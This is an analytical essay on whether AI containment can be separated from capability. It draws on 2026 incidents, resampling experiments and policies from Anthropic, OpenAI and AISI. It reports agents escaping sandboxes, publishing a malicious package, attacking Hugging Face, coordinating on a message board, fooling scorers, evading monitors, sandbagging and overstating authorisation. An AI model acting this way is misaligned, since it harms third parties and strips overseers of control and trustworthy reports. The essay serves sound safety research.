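Comparisons within AISI's evaluation are somewhat more informative, because the models worked on the same two ranges. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. Mythos 5 almost certainly behaved worse in this evaluation, but these numbers don't show whether that was because it was more skilled or more willing to take such actions.

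### What greater capability changed

The agents' hacking skill was one cause of the breach at OpenAI. They had to exploit flaws in the package service to get out through it, including some its maker did not know about. A model that could not find such flaws would have stayed inside, even if it had tried to get the answers. Skill also made the consequences worse, because the agents then found flaws at Hugging Face and gained control of its systems within hours.

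The agents' skill was one of several causes. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, many agents had received tasks that nobody has solved, and agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. These conditions made the agents more likely to attempt a breach, and their skill made an attempt more likely to succeed, so the incident involved both probabilities in the formula for expected breaches.

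The message board makes it harder to judge risk from an individual model's test score, because agents can use what others have discovered. One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced a technique that another agent had already used against Hugging Face, and another used login details it found on the board. If agents can communicate, the operator has to plan for what they can do together. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't measure that combined ability, because each attempt starts from scratch.

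In Anthropic's incidents, a mistake opened the boundary, not the models' capability. The attacks that followed required some hacking skill, but not exceptional skill, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had enough in January. In the Mythos 5 incident, the ability to keep working for many hours probably mattered more than hacking skill. The model had to get past a series of practical obstacles to publish the package, and a weaker model might have given up.

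However, more capable models did not always cause more damage. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in that report, had caused the most serious harm. The internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5 but stopped after identifying its target as real. Later experiments suggest this was partly luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. Once a model could reach outside systems, the outcome depended heavily on how it interpreted its situation and which real systems it happened to find.

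Capability affected whether it was reasonable to give AISI's agents internet access, even though they needed no skill to reach the internet and their most ambitious attacks failed. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The same connection became more dangerous as the agents got better at long tasks and at deceiving people, without any change to the network.

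An engineer who treats containment as a separate problem could have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI by blocking all internet access, which takes less work than measuring the capabilities of every new model. But AISI allowed access to make its measurements more realistic. To decide whether the realism was worth the risk, its staff needed an up-to-date estimate of what the agents might do with the connection. Instead, they were relying on a judgement made for weaker models.

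## Experiments on whether models cross a boundary unasked

The motive form of the orthogonality objection holds only for a model that would not try to cross the boundary. The incidents show that some models do try. Anthropic and OpenAI later ran experiments to find out how often those models would try again and what would have stopped them.

### Rerunning the incidents with altered evidence

A single incident doesn't show whether the model would usually do the same thing. To find out, Anthropic used resampling: researchers cut off the record of a run shortly before a harmful action and had the model continue from there many times. They then altered something in the record, such as a sign that the target was real, and repeated this. A second model checked whether each continuation included the harmful action. If the action became rarer, the change probably caused the drop. When a continuation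 ran for several steps, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems.

The run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package worried Anthropic most. The researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to the plan and added clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them, the same as without the added signs. In one continuation, it noted that the package registry looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and wrote "proceeding regardless".

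Only an explicit statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. It never did so in continuations where the researchers had inserted a line saying that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of these continuations, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real when shown that evidence out of context. Anthropic showed each result from the original run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%. Something about being in the middle of the task changed how it read the evidence, so testers can't assume that a model that answers correctly when shown results in isolation will apply the same knowledge during a task.

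Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It already accepted that the company it was attacking was real, so more proof of this made almost no difference, but evidence that it had no permission did change its behavior.

| What the researchers added to the record | Opus 4.7 did something to the real company's site | It did more than read, such as changing data or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
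| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

This is good news for operators, because an instruction is easy to add, and none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents had said which systems were in scope. But the effect may not last. With Mythos 5, the researchers inserted a reminder into a run of nearly 1,900 actions, saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% after three more turns. The experiment tested reminders given in the middle of an attack, so a rule stated at the start might work better, but an operator shouldn't count on one instruction to remain effective for a whole run.

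Resampling is biased towards bad behaviour because each continuation starts from a record in which the model has already started to go wrong, and it may carry on. The invented replies may also be unconvincing, and the model that grades the continuations may be too strict or too lenient. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between altered and unaltered records than in any single percentage, because the comparisons depend less on how strict the grader is.

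### Comparing models in simulations

Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents to see what models do from the start of a task. In one, the model gets a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet and can solve it only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model gets ordinary work in software, data or machine learning, or systems administration. It can't finish the work without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox, which nobody asks it to do.

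| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary during ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, a newer and larger model, although Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try.

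These results support the motive form of the objection only if the better-behaved models are at least as good at hacking. Otherwise, they may have behaved better because they saw fewer opportunities to misbehave. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests. Yet it took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to cross the sandbox boundary. Opus 5 is a weaker example because it did substantially worse than Mythos 5.1 on hacking tests, so its low rates could partly reflect lower skill.

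Propensity can therefore fall while capability stays the same or rises. The strongest models also aren't always the worst behaved. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less aligned overall than its recent Opus and Mythos models, which are more capable.

A training experiment suggests one reason for the difference. Anthropic built some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that version, a decision it now considers a mistake.

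In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such alignment tasks. It then scored how far the copy and the released Mythos 5 twisted evidence to justify what they were doing, from 1 (best) to 10. The copy had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. This comparison is better evidence about cause than one between two finished models, since both versions share the same earlier training. But the experiment measured the models' reasoning, not how often they tried to escape or how well they could hack.

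Anthropic designed the capture-the-flag simulation to reproduce what Mythos 5 had done, which is one reason to doubt the comparison between finished models. Such a test tends to make Mythos 5 look worse than models whose particular failings nobody designed a test for. AISI's cyber ranges did not have this bias, but Mythos 5 stood out there too. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI systems, attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in those tests to Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5 and its successor is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

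A fall in attempts reduces expected breaches only if it outweighs any rise in skill. In the capture-the-flag simulation, Mythos 5.1's attempt rate was about 2.5 times lower than Mythos 5's. By the formula for expected breaches, that would cancel out a 2.5-fold rise in the chance that an attempt succeeds. Skill can differ between models by much more than that, as it did between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on some SandboxEscapeBench containers.

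### The same model in a different set-up

Developers can also change how often a model misbehaves without retraining it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. Agents in the original evaluations had run with short, generic instructions. OpenAI found that switching to the software and standing instructions it uses in its products, which encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

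OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Its report gives the ratio but not the two rates, and names the production software as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another. OpenAI also changed the software and the instructions together, so the published result doesn't show which mattered more.

Even so, a 100-fold difference is larger than any calculable ratio between models in Anthropic's simulations. Supporters of the motive form can reasonably cite it, because the underlying model was presumably just as skilled in both set-ups. The difference also makes propensity harder to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's answers to questions predict its behaviour as an agent, and OpenAI's result suggests that even one agent's test results may poorly predict the behaviour of another agent built on the same model.

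For containment, an operator needs to know how often a model crosses a boundary unasked in the set-up the operator actually uses. A company that measured a low rate in its product could not assume the same rate in its own capability tests, where it might replace the product's instructions with shorter ones. Testers could keep the product's instructions and switch off only the filters, but they would then have to check that the instructions were not also lowering the capability score.

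A 100-fold reduction may still leave many attempts. Suppose that agents in the generic set-up tried to compromise something in 1,000 of 10,000 runs, and that 40% of attempts succeeded. The testers should expect 400 breaches. If attempts fell 100-fold, they should still expect four, and OpenAI's agents needed only one shared route out to reach Hugging Face.

### Persistence and impossible tasks

The case for separating propensity from capability is weakest for persistence. A persistent model does better on hacking tests because it tries another approach when the first one fails. Once every permitted approach has failed, it can keep trying new ones only by doing something that wasn't permitted.

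OpenAI's account of its research model shows how training can encourage models to cross boundaries unasked. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and give it a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had more privileges than it should have, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. Training then rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI tries to fix broken tasks like this one, but says it can't catch them all in such large training runs. When it reviewed the model's written reasoning from one run, it found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had become more common as training went on.

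The same pattern appeared during the ExploitGym evaluation. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task and used less legitimate methods the longer they worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Many were trying to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. Whether an agent crossed a boundary evidently depended on the other agents around it as well as its task, and a test of one agent working alone would miss their influence.

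Anthropic's experiments suggest that models cross a boundary more because their task is impossible than because of any wish to attack. In one incident, an internal research model's practice target had shut down. Anthropic reran the episode with an added instruction that, if the environment had failed, the model could end the task with a command and a valid reason, and would not be penalised. When the rerun started from the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. It gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns that started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real.

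Without this option, the model kept working even when it was certain its targets were real. In another rerun, the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. It never attacked the real systems in front of it, but it always began searching for simulated ones instead. Anthropic points out that a model that keeps searching could eventually mistake a real target for a simulated one. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times before and during its own incident, but a faulty command prevented it.

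Training that rewards shortcuts can itself make a model much more likely to cross a boundary. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face in which the software flaws were easy to exploit, so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat on tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.

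This evidence gives some support to both sides. The simulation required little skill, so the difference came from what training had taught the model to do, and in principle developers can change that without making the model worse at hacking. But developers teach skill and persistence largely in the same way, by rewarding models for completing hard tasks, and flawed tasks also reward cheating. The history of Mythos 5 shows that developers can also have a commercial reason not to fix the problem, since a model that accepts failure more readily may seem lazy.

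Mythos 5.1 is strong at hacking, yet in the simulated coding tasks it stayed within the boundary every time, even though it could not finish them without crossing it. This shows that hacking skill doesn't have to come with boundary-crossing. Developers who want the skill alone therefore have to train models both to hack well and to respect boundaries, and test again whenever they make a model more capable or more persistent.

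### What models make of a simulation

In every run of Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation where a model did something severely harmful, it had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

The models were right that they were in a simulation, which makes the rates hard to interpret. A model might attack a simulated company because it can tell that nobody will be hurt, and the simulation would then overstate the danger. Anthropic gives the example of messages from supposed humans that were written by a language model and read that way. But the incidents show that models can also mistake the real internet for a simulation. If a model will attack whenever it believes its surroundings are fake, the operator's safety depends on the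 model never making that mistake.

The error could also run the other way if a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic looks for signs of this inside its models with interpretability tools, which translate some of a model's internal activity into words. A judge model then scores each test transcript for whether awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the share of transcripts with a high score rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. Its main complaint is that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. That is a serious gap for anyone choosing a sandbox, because the 43% figure doesn't show whether the measured propensity is too high or too low.

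### Why a low rate does not justify a weak sandbox

How often a model crosses a boundary in one scenario can be a poor guide to how often it will in another. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the capture-the-flag runs but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Opus 5 held back every time when Anthropic put it at the decisive point in the record of Mythos 5's incident, but it almost never held back at a similar point in the record of the internal research model's incident.

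Anthropic's pre-release tests did not include a hacking exercise that had no solution within scope and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. A low rate of unasked boundary crossing in one model is therefore weak evidence about the next.

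Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the coding simulation, yet an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in a real sandbox. Inside Anthropic, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but ten million outputs could still include up to 1,000 such cases.

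Even a low rate of unprompted attempts doesn't measure how often a model would cross a boundary when someone asks it to. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. An attacker who puts a false claim of authorisation in a file the model reads might persuade it to do something it would not have done unasked.

Most of these measurements also come from the companies that built the models. Those companies chose the scenarios, and in Anthropic's case other Claude models simulated the outside world and often graded the results. Anthropic has published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation. Outsiders have had less access to OpenAI's research model. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts, but the transcripts were so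 long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't run the model, so they couldn't repeat its decisions under altered conditions as Anthropic had done with its own models. The developers have published plenty of unflattering results, which counts in their favour, but they may still have overlooked the scenarios in which their models would do worst.

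Even without these problems, a tester who saw no attempts in 150 realistic runs, the number Anthropic used for its capture-the-flag simulation, could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at most 2%. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 200 attempts. Those attempts would lead to an expected 80 breaches in a container that 40% of attempts can break, compared with 0.2 in a sandbox that one attempt in 1,000 can break.

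## How evaluators and developers now set the strength of a sandbox

A low rate of unasked attempts doesn't justify a weak sandbox, so operators need another basis for deciding how strong a sandbox should be. Under a graded policy, they use stronger isolation for more capable models and riskier tests. Under a uniform policy, they use the same strong isolation for every run. Operators with a uniform policy don't need to know what each model can do, so if such policies worked well, that would be good evidence that capability and containment are separable in practice.

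### Grading isolation by capability

Under AISI's 2025 sandboxing protocol, the technical leads and a senior person responsible for the evaluation choose levels of isolation for tooling, host and network case by case. When AISI released the protocol, it was mainly concerned that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It was still researching defences against models that might deliberately attack their sandboxes.

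A graded policy saves effort, because testers can run a weak model in a quick, convenient container and keep VMs for the tests that need them. It also lets them give an agent more freedom where realism matters. But the policy depends on an up-to-date estimate of capability, and AISI admits that it updated its estimate too slowly before its July incident. The mistake affected only the network axis. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents with the loosest network restrictions were the ones it had told to hack, with the developers' filters turned off.

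OpenAI revised its controls much faster when it tested Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. It introduced stricter controls for its more capable models and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

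Even with this quick response, the model had already been running under controls meant for less capable models. A model also becomes more capable during training, before anyone has a score for it. OpenAI reduced the delay by acting as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, and it confirmed the rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI didn't relax Astra's isolation when the model behaved well. In tests that offered a tempting target outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target 56% of the time and Astra never did. Two days after OpenAI published this result, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still listed stricter isolation among the model's protections. In this case, at least, a developer with good evidence about how its model tends to behave still based containment on what the model could do.

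Greater capability can also lead developers to loosen containment, because a more useful agent is worth giving more access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access had since become routine and had made its developers more productive. Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but an agent with more access can do more damage when it fails.

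### One strong level for everything

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a policy that is partly the same for all models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written or other untrusted code. OpenAI's later technical report requires VM-based sandboxes for "high-risk or untrusted model code". If all model-written code counts as untrusted, as the August announcement suggests, even a weak model's code needs a VM. OpenAI adds a stricter level above this minimum for its most capable models and for all cyber work.

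Anthropic's rules for outside testers are closer to a uniform policy but narrower in scope. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, asks every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices. By default, these organisations must run all their cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox without internet access, regardless of the model's score. The rules don't apply to customers who use models with the safeguards on.

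| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Does it need a capability estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 2025 protocol | The model's capability and the stakes of the test | Yes |
| OpenAI's VM requirement | Whether the model's code is high-risk or untrusted | Not for untrusted code |
| OpenAI's strictest security level | Whether the work involves Astra, a cyber model or any cyber task | Only for non-cyber work |
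| OpenAI's live monitoring of training and tests | Whether a model with tools is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | Whether the test is a cyber test of an unreleased model with reduced safeguards | No |

Isolation strong enough for the best model is more than many runs need. Docker, a company that makes widely used container software, still recommends containers for lightweight packaging, according to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*. It recommends microVMs when an autonomous program needs to use Docker's own functions extensively but can't be trusted with the host. Docker therefore bases its recommendations on the task and the access it requires, which an operator can know without testing the model.

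Raising the minimum can delay training and use more computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. Most of this disruption came from the one-time change of systems, but monitoring is a continuing demand. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

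A uniform policy fails when models become capable enough to escape a sandbox of fixed strength. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox from which its agents escaped. Those tests had not found the flaws in the package service that the agents later used. The VM that Trail of Bits' researcher updated and strengthened in August also failed to contain a model that was soon out of date.

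It is harder to judge how long today's strongest isolation will last. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of the sandbox of a hardened web browser. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, using a flaw it had found itself. On a different set of targets, the testing company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. These results, all from OpenAI's system card, don't necessarily conflict, since "hardened" can mean different things. A high enough fixed level of isolation may hold for some time, but only measuring new models against it can show that it is about to fail. Developers with a uniform policy therefore don't need a score before each run, but they still have to measure capability.

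### Closed by default, layered and watched

Many of the changes that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI made after the summer's incidents require no capability score. All three now restrict outgoing connections more tightly. AISI used to give agents internet access by default in its cyber tests and now requires a reason for it. Anthropic requires its partners to block all connections from a test environment except those to the model, and to check this before every evaluation. OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, such as the package service its agents had used to get online.

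Stricter sandboxes make tests less realistic. AISI is building finer network controls, which it hopes will preserve most of the realism. Anthropic will consider exceptions for unreleased models if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

The three organisations also want more than one barrier between an agent and the outside. Anthropic concluded that its cyber tests had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It searched recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach external systems. Models had used several misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. OpenAI now has one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding infrastructure.

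How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether the two layers fail independently. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each layer. If the layers fail independently, it gets through both 1 time in 10,000. If a single flaw opens both, the second layer adds nothing. Capability still matters when the layers are independent. A stronger model that gets through each layer 1 time in 10 gets through both 1 time in 100, so a tenfold improvement against each layer becomes a hundredfold improvement against the pair. Two layers would still be ten times safer than one against that model.

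Live monitoring is meant to catch what the barriers miss. AISI's general security monitoring took three days to detect its July incident, so AISI has added live monitoring of evaluations. Anthropic built an automatic detector that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff had investigated an alert about the same evaluation and let it continue.

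OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring after learning exactly what happened, so this finding doesn't show how well it would catch a different kind of incident. Monitors can also become less reliable as models improve. Part of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being noticed, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI has mostly seen this evasion when it asked for it, but an operator can't assume that a monitor tested on one model will work equally well on the next.

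Organisations can adopt all these measures without consulting a benchmark, which is the best evidence in current practice for treating containment as its own discipline. But they still have to decide where the measures apply, and a gap between teams can leave something unprotected. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place.

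### Official guidance since August

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has recommended both a fixed minimum and controls that vary with risk. Marchand and colleagues cite its recommendation to use at least a hypervisor, which rules out plain containers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre's interim advice of August 20 is that organisations should work out what could go wrong with an agent's instructions, tools and networks, then choose controls to match, with robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses. The NCSC also warns that agents may find flaws in the controls themselves. The news site digit.fyi reports that the centre expects good practice to change and is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

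In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA followed with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), using "super intelligence" where most people write "artificial intelligence". The ten practices are voluntary and build on ordinary cybersecurity standards. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, so an organisation needs some idea of its model's capability to know whether they apply. The agencies attribute the new difficulties mainly to the agents' autonomy and advanced cyber capabilities.

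Their definition of a "control incident" covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, even if the operator never stated those limits. AISI's July incident would probably qualify even though its VMs held, because the definition doesn't require a broken sandbox. Australia's official cyber security website also has guidance on the subject, *Securing AI testing environments*.

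One of the US practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents run again. OpenAI's experience in July shows how hard this is. It fixed the package service and resumed its cyber evaluations, and a day later agents had internet access again. Checking that the old weakness was fixed could not have revealed the new weaknesses.

### Having models attack the sandbox first

Developers increasingly tell models to find unknown weaknesses in their sandboxes. Anthropic has used its models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, and now has unreleased models try to break out of its VM software so that engineers can fix the flaws the models find. OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly. It argues that checking a system once is not enough, because several changes that look harmless can combine to create a weakness.

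Anthropic asks its outside partners to test the sandbox before they run an evaluation, using the model they are about to evaluate. The model first reviews the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial takes place without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, which would contain the model if it escaped the first.

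This practice ties the required strength of a sandbox directly to the model's capability. The trial shows whether this model can break this sandbox, which an engineer using a benchmark has to guess from scores on other targets. The trial also gets harder as models improve, so a sandbox that passed with last year's model has to pass again with this year's. The people responsible for containment therefore need access to a version of the newest model that will attack when asked.

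Passing the trial is weaker evidence than failing it. If a model never escapes in 300 independent attempts, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of success is at most about 1% per attempt. If the model then runs 10,000 times and tries to escape unasked in 1% of those runs, it will make 100 attempts. At the upper limit of 1%, the engineer should expect one of them to succeed. Anthropic advises partners to carry out the trial at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

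The model may also fail to escape because it isn't trying as hard as it could. GPT-5.2 often asked for proof of authorisation when Marchand and colleagues told it to break out of a container. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could also underperform deliberately without being detected. Engineers can partly guard against this by having several different models attack the same sandbox. Engineers who can't get a leading model with its cyber filters off have to test with a weaker attacker than the one they may later need to contain.

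## Restricting what a model will do and who may use it

Developers can also limit the model instead of changing the sandbox. They can try to train a model that is worse at hacking, add safeguards that keep it from using that skill, or restrict who may use it. If any of these kept offensive capability low, a sandbox that holds today's models could also hold later ones, and its engineers would not need to track capability scores.

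### Training a model to be worse at hacking

A model without offensive skill would be easier to contain everywhere, including in tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two ways developers can try to produce one. They can remove particular abilities after the model's initial training, which is called targeted unlearning, or train the model on plausible but incorrect information, which is called false learning. Both methods are largely experimental and not widely used against offensive cyber skill, according to the Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

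One difficulty is that hacking skill overlaps with coding skill. Anthropic (2026) described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and credited its coding ability for its success at finding and exploiting flaws. Defenders need much of the same skill. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved about ten times as many ExploitGym tasks as Opus 4.6. These results are what one would expect if defenders and attackers draw on the same ability, though a comparison of two models can't establish a rule.

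Developers might aim for a narrower model that finds flaws but can't write exploits. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considers a model that can act on vulnerabilities much more dangerous than one that only discovers them. Results from Claude Opus 4.7 hint that a model can be good at finding flaws without being as good at exploiting them. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, yet companies used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product. But it often gave up early on ExploitGym, so its low score may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill.

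Writing attacks also has defensive uses. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) advises software teams to treat a reported flaw as unconfirmed until the report includes a reproducible demonstration. A model that couldn't demonstrate its findings would leave people with more checking to do and would be of little use to engineers who want a strong attacker to test their sandbox.

Even if unlearning worked well, the developer would first have to train a model with the skill and contain it until the skill was removed. OpenAI's agents were already trying to get around network restrictions during training in May.

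### One model, two sets of safeguards

Developers mostly leave a model's offensive cyber capability in place and try to prevent its misuse. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, but the Forum notes that this changes the model's behaviour without altering its underlying capability, and that further training on harmful examples can undo the refusal training. They also add classifiers, which check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A classifier may be a language model instructed to look for misuse, a model trained for the job, or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity. Probes take little compute to run but usually need retraining for each new version of the model.

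An attacker and a defender may make the same request, which is a problem for all classifiers. Telling them apart may require information about who is asking and what the target is, which the request may not include. An attacker can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and Anthropic relies on safeguards to separate them. Fable's classifiers block exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same arrangement when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

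Anthropic also keeps adjusting how much Fable blocks. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. If both versions received the same mix of requests, either at least that share of the older version's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary or the new version lets some harmful requests through. The number of blocks isn't enough to tell which is true, because that depends on what people were asking for.

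Safeguards can also help protect a customer's sandbox. A classifier that blocks exploit writing should hinder an agent that starts writing an exploit against its own sandbox. It is less likely to help if the agent finds an open connection or a working password, since using either can look like ordinary administration. Most of the incidents at Anthropic involved techniques that simple.

### Limiting who may use a model

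Anthropic's largest access restriction began on April 7, 2026, with Project Glasswing. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The programme soon had about 50 partners. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that another 150 joined later, from more than fifteen countries and from sectors such as energy, water and healthcare.

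Anthropic relaxed the restriction in steps. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a small group. In October, it reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams can apply for the level that suits their work. Anthropic says business customers can apply for any tier, while independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access.

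OpenAI has made similar arrangements. It introduced a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and began testing it with a selected group, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*. Trail of Bits had early access to the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Vetting is hard to do well. The Forum warns that applicants can fabricate credentials or change employers, that a legitimate organisation may employ someone who misuses the access, and that manual checks don't scale. Strict requirements can also exclude small organisations that can't afford to meet them.

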